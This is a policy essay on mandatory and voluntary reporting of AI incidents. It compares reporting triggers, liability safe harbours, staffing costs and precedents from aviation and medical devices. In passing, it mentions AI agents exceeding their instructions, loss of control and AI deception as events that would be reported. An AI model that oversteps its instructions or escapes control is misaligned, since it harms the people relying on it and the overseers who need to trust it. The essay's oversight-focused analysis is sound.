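Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, make the best case for starting with a narrow duty. They argue that broad criteria bring in many poor reports, which make the serious ones harder to find. An authority that starts with a few severe events can learn how to handle them and add others later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this with Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medical products. Gailmard and colleagues admit that a narrow start could direct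 scarce resources towards speculative dangers and that existing problems such as bias still matter.

Vague triggers also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers when federal rules didn't make clear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for problems it had said were unrelated to safety. New York's original phrase, "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", could have led to similar disputes. The deception category in the current text has the same weakness because it still requires proof of increased risk.

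A clearer trigger would name the event and require neither harm nor increased risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does this for two items on California's list by deleting the words about death and injury, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Thefts of weights are rare and fairly easy to recognise, so requiring a report of every theft would produce few useless reports. Loss of control is harder to apply because the bill's definitions, like those in the state laws, don't include it.

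### Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity

People and companies often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting AI incidents could also expose companies to litigation, which would make a reporting duty hard to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that reporting lowers this risk, because a company that learned from incidents and fixed its product can prove it acted reasonably.

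Her reply works for a company that reports a fault and repairs it. But if a company reports the same fault three times without repairing it, the next plaintiff could use those reports as evidence. That gives the company a reason to repair the fault, but also a reason to stop recording faults. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms intentionally keep less documentation when they fear it will be used against them.

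Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect a company from penalties if it reported promptly and honestly and hadn't been wilfully negligent. Too much protection could harm victims. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the facts behind it. Suppose a chatbot's maker tells a regulator that it has found dangerous medical advice in a dead user's conversations. The family's lawyers couldn't use the report in court, but they could still demand the conversations.

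Some fear of exposure is useful, so a full safe harbour might produce more reports but less caution. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

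Publicity is a separate problem, because a company that voluntarily reports its failures looks worse than a rival that has the same failures and keeps quiet. A mandatory duty removes this disadvantage if every competitor obeys it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how much the companies use it.

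### How many people would it take to read the reports?

A single notice takes little time to write. *RTFB the RAISE Act* gives a two-sentence example, which states the date of a break-in and says the break-in makes the developer more worried about future ones. Deciding whether an event qualifies can take much longer, especially if several lawyers have to agree.

The authority's workload depends mostly on near misses, because they are far more common than harmful events. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Near misses can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that collects them for AI.

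The table shows how many extra staff an authority would need if it received 1,000 reports of serious AI incidents a year and decided to collect near misses as well. Each employee has about 1,600 hours a year for reading. All the inputs are assumptions, though the second row is close to the hospital study's ratio of harmless events to those with major harm.

| Near misses per serious incident | Extra reports a year | Staff at 5 minutes each | Staff at 20 minutes each | Staff at 60 minutes each |
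|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | Less than 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | 80,000 | 4 | 17 | 50 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 16 | 63 | 188 |

At $150,000 per employee, the 63 readers in the last row would cost about $9.4 million a year. Gailmard and colleagues note that the entire 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was $10 million. If 1% of the 300,000 reports also needed a 40-hour investigation, the authority would have to hire another 75 people, more than it would need for reading.

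If software sorted the reports first and staff read only one in ten, the work would take about six readers instead of 63. But the software could miss the most useful near-miss reports, which reveal new problems, because software is best at recognising familiar ones.

A duty limited to frontier developers would be much easier to manage. Even if they sent an authority 30,000 reports a year, in line with the tens of thousands of agent incidents known by September 2026, six people spending 20 minutes on each could read them all. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) likewise says that reporting systems don't necessarily need massive new spending or new agencies. The burden is therefore a weak argument against requiring a few very rich developers to report more kinds of incidents, though it is a good argument against collecting every near miss from every company that uses AI.

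### Late standards and pressure to simplify

In Europe, worries about competitiveness added to the pressure for lighter rules. Raposo notes that the amendments postponing the high-risk rules came with talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction".

Late technical standards, the main official reason for the delay, are a fair reason to delay requirements such as accuracy and data quality, because a company can't easily design a product to meet an unfinished standard. They are a weaker reason to delay incident reporting, because a provider doesn't need a data quality standard to tell an authority that somebody has died. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have a duty to report incidents without any official standard in place.

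The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and still required reports about high-risk systems from August 2026. Some companies would have had to decide whether their systems were high-risk before the guidance was complete, and a few would have got it wrong. That seems a minor drawback compared with gaining more than a year of reports.

Lawmakers often act only after a disaster. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety tests. Gailmard and colleagues recount that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Congress didn't require them to report adverse reactions until 1962.

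AI law has followed a similar pattern. California named a chatbot law after a boy who died, and Canada's chatbot bill followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting. CFO Dive reported that House members introduced the FRONTIER Act around the time OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cyber incidents involving their models, although the members had probably been drafting the bill for some time. Rules that follow a tragedy tend to be tailored to it, as the California law's focus on children shows.

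### Too many authorities

Each new reporting duty can add another authority and another form, which gives companies a good argument against it. Wei and Heim report, for example, that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them overlapping. This burdens companies and scatters the information, so no agency sees all of it.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Congress would write the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states, so companies would have one set of rules to follow. But if Congress copied the three states' definition of a critical safety incident, their narrow reporting trigger would apply nationwide, and no state could return to anything like New York's original text.

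The FRONTIER Act would also limit the states, but in exchange it would widen the trigger for reporting and let state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports. That makes it the better option for anyone who wants more reporting.

There are also practical reasons to involve the federal government. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise and political standing to deal with national security threats. They point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could tell the American government what it learns about American companies.

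A shared reporting desk could reduce the paperwork without settling who is in charge. The US Coast Guard runs one, the National Response Center, for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Anyone who discovers one of these contacts the center, which forwards the report to the right agency.

### Which gaps are sensible?

Some gaps are probably deliberate and do little damage. Gailmard and colleagues note that the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission and the road-safety regulator already have powers over unsafe or deceptive products, including those that use AI. They recommend sending reports about AI in medical devices through the FDA's existing system instead of building a new one. Thierer similarly prefers a reporting duty focused on critical incidents, because he thinks sweeping requirements would burden companies and collect information that nobody needs.

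Narrow reporting duties make sense for invented court citations, which opposing lawyers can find and judges can punish. They also make sense for most voice-clone scams, because the victim and the bank know far more about the scam than the company that made the cloning tool.

The argument fails where no court, police force or regulator would otherwise hear of the event in time. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer may be the only one who knows. A slightly biased hiring tool can also go unchallenged in court for years, because nobody sues until somebody notices the pattern.

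### What happened in aviation, railways and medicine

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others can report near misses and other hazards to it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of roughly 40,000 a year. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes reporters' names. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, so a pilot who reports a mistake can avoid a licence suspension.

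Aviation also has many sources of information. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reaching the FAA's systems, where at least ten other sources supplemented the main one. This is an unusually good result, but a bird strike is easier to notice than a biased recommendation because it is a distinct event that often leaves a mark on the aircraft.

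The same approach did badly on the railways. American regulators copied the aviation system, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it didn't work.

AI developers may behave more like railway companies than like pilots. Wei and Heim note that strong competition makes AI companies reluctant to share technical details, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI engineers also lack a pilot's main incentive to report, which is to protect a licence, so a regulator would have to offer something else.

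Medical device reporting shows that a legal duty can produce many reports that people would not submit voluntarily. The FDA says it receives more than two million medical device reports each year. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central reporting system, because the law requires them to.

A large number of reports can still be an incomplete record. In 1986, the audit office of the US Congress found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. That figure is too old to be good evidence of the rate today, but it helps to explain why Congress in 1990 required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. The American state laws on frontier models place no equivalent duty on organisations that use the models.

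Raw counts of reports can also mislead, as Gailmard and colleagues warn. Suppose an authority receives 50 reports about one diagnostic tool and 10 about another. If doctors used the first a million times and the second 50,000 times, the second produced four times as many reports per use. Authorities would therefore need figures on use as well as reports of failures, and few current duties require them.

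### What the main proposals would add

**Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.** *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes that the United States combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The authors' research centre, CSET, adds in its summary that a safety board should investigate incidents. Citizens' reports could reveal harms that companies miss or ignore, but an authority would have to separate them from ordinary complaints, and many would never reach it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, while only 10% had told a government agency. The proposal would work better if companies had to pass serious complaints on to the authority.

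An investigative board could explain what caused a failure, which most short reports don't do. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for American transport accidents. It can't fine anyone, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. An AI board would need trained investigators and access to developers' logs, so it could examine only a few cases a year.

A reporting duty can start narrow and grow. Gailmard and colleagues would require core developers to report a few severe events and let everyone else report voluntarily. The authority would then adjust the list as it learned more. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometrics. But New York narrowed its reporting trigger before it ever applied, so a duty won't necessarily grow on its own. A fixed date for reviewing the definition would help, as would giving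 an agency the power to change it.

**Separate systems for learning and punishment.** Wei and Heim suggest that a government might need two systems if it wants both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible. A developer could report deaths to a regulator that can fine it, and near misses to a body that can't. Developers could then be more candid about near misses, but this would require a second organisation and rules for events that seem harmless at first but are later found to have killed someone.

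**A common form.** The OECD has published a framework of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is meant as a global benchmark and uses the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. If the EU, California and South Korea all accepted the same form, a company could write one report for all three, and researchers could compare the results. This is probably the least burdensome proposal. It would improve the reports that authorities already receive, but it would close none of the gaps because it adds no duty to report.

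Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for events that don't need an immediate response. A developer whose agents exceeded their instructions 400 times in three months could send one table of the types of behaviour and describe the ten worst cases. Reading 400 notices at 20 minutes each would take an official about 133 hours, while the table might take a day. A summary may arrive too late to help a victim, so the most severe events would still need a prompt notice. The totals must also be meaningful, unlike California's planned count of how often chatbots refer users to crisis services.

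Arnold and Llerena also propose matching a report's length to the event that triggers it. A law could require two sentences about many kinds of event and a full report on only a few. This would address much of the objection that reporting is burdensome, and the authority could ask for more when a short notice looked worrying.

The Future Society wants the US government to run a central database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. The mandatory part could cover a death after bad advice from a chatbot, which the state laws on frontier models leave out. Reporting discrimination or the attack on Hugging Face would be voluntary, and the railways' experience suggests that few companies would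 do so unless they got something in return.
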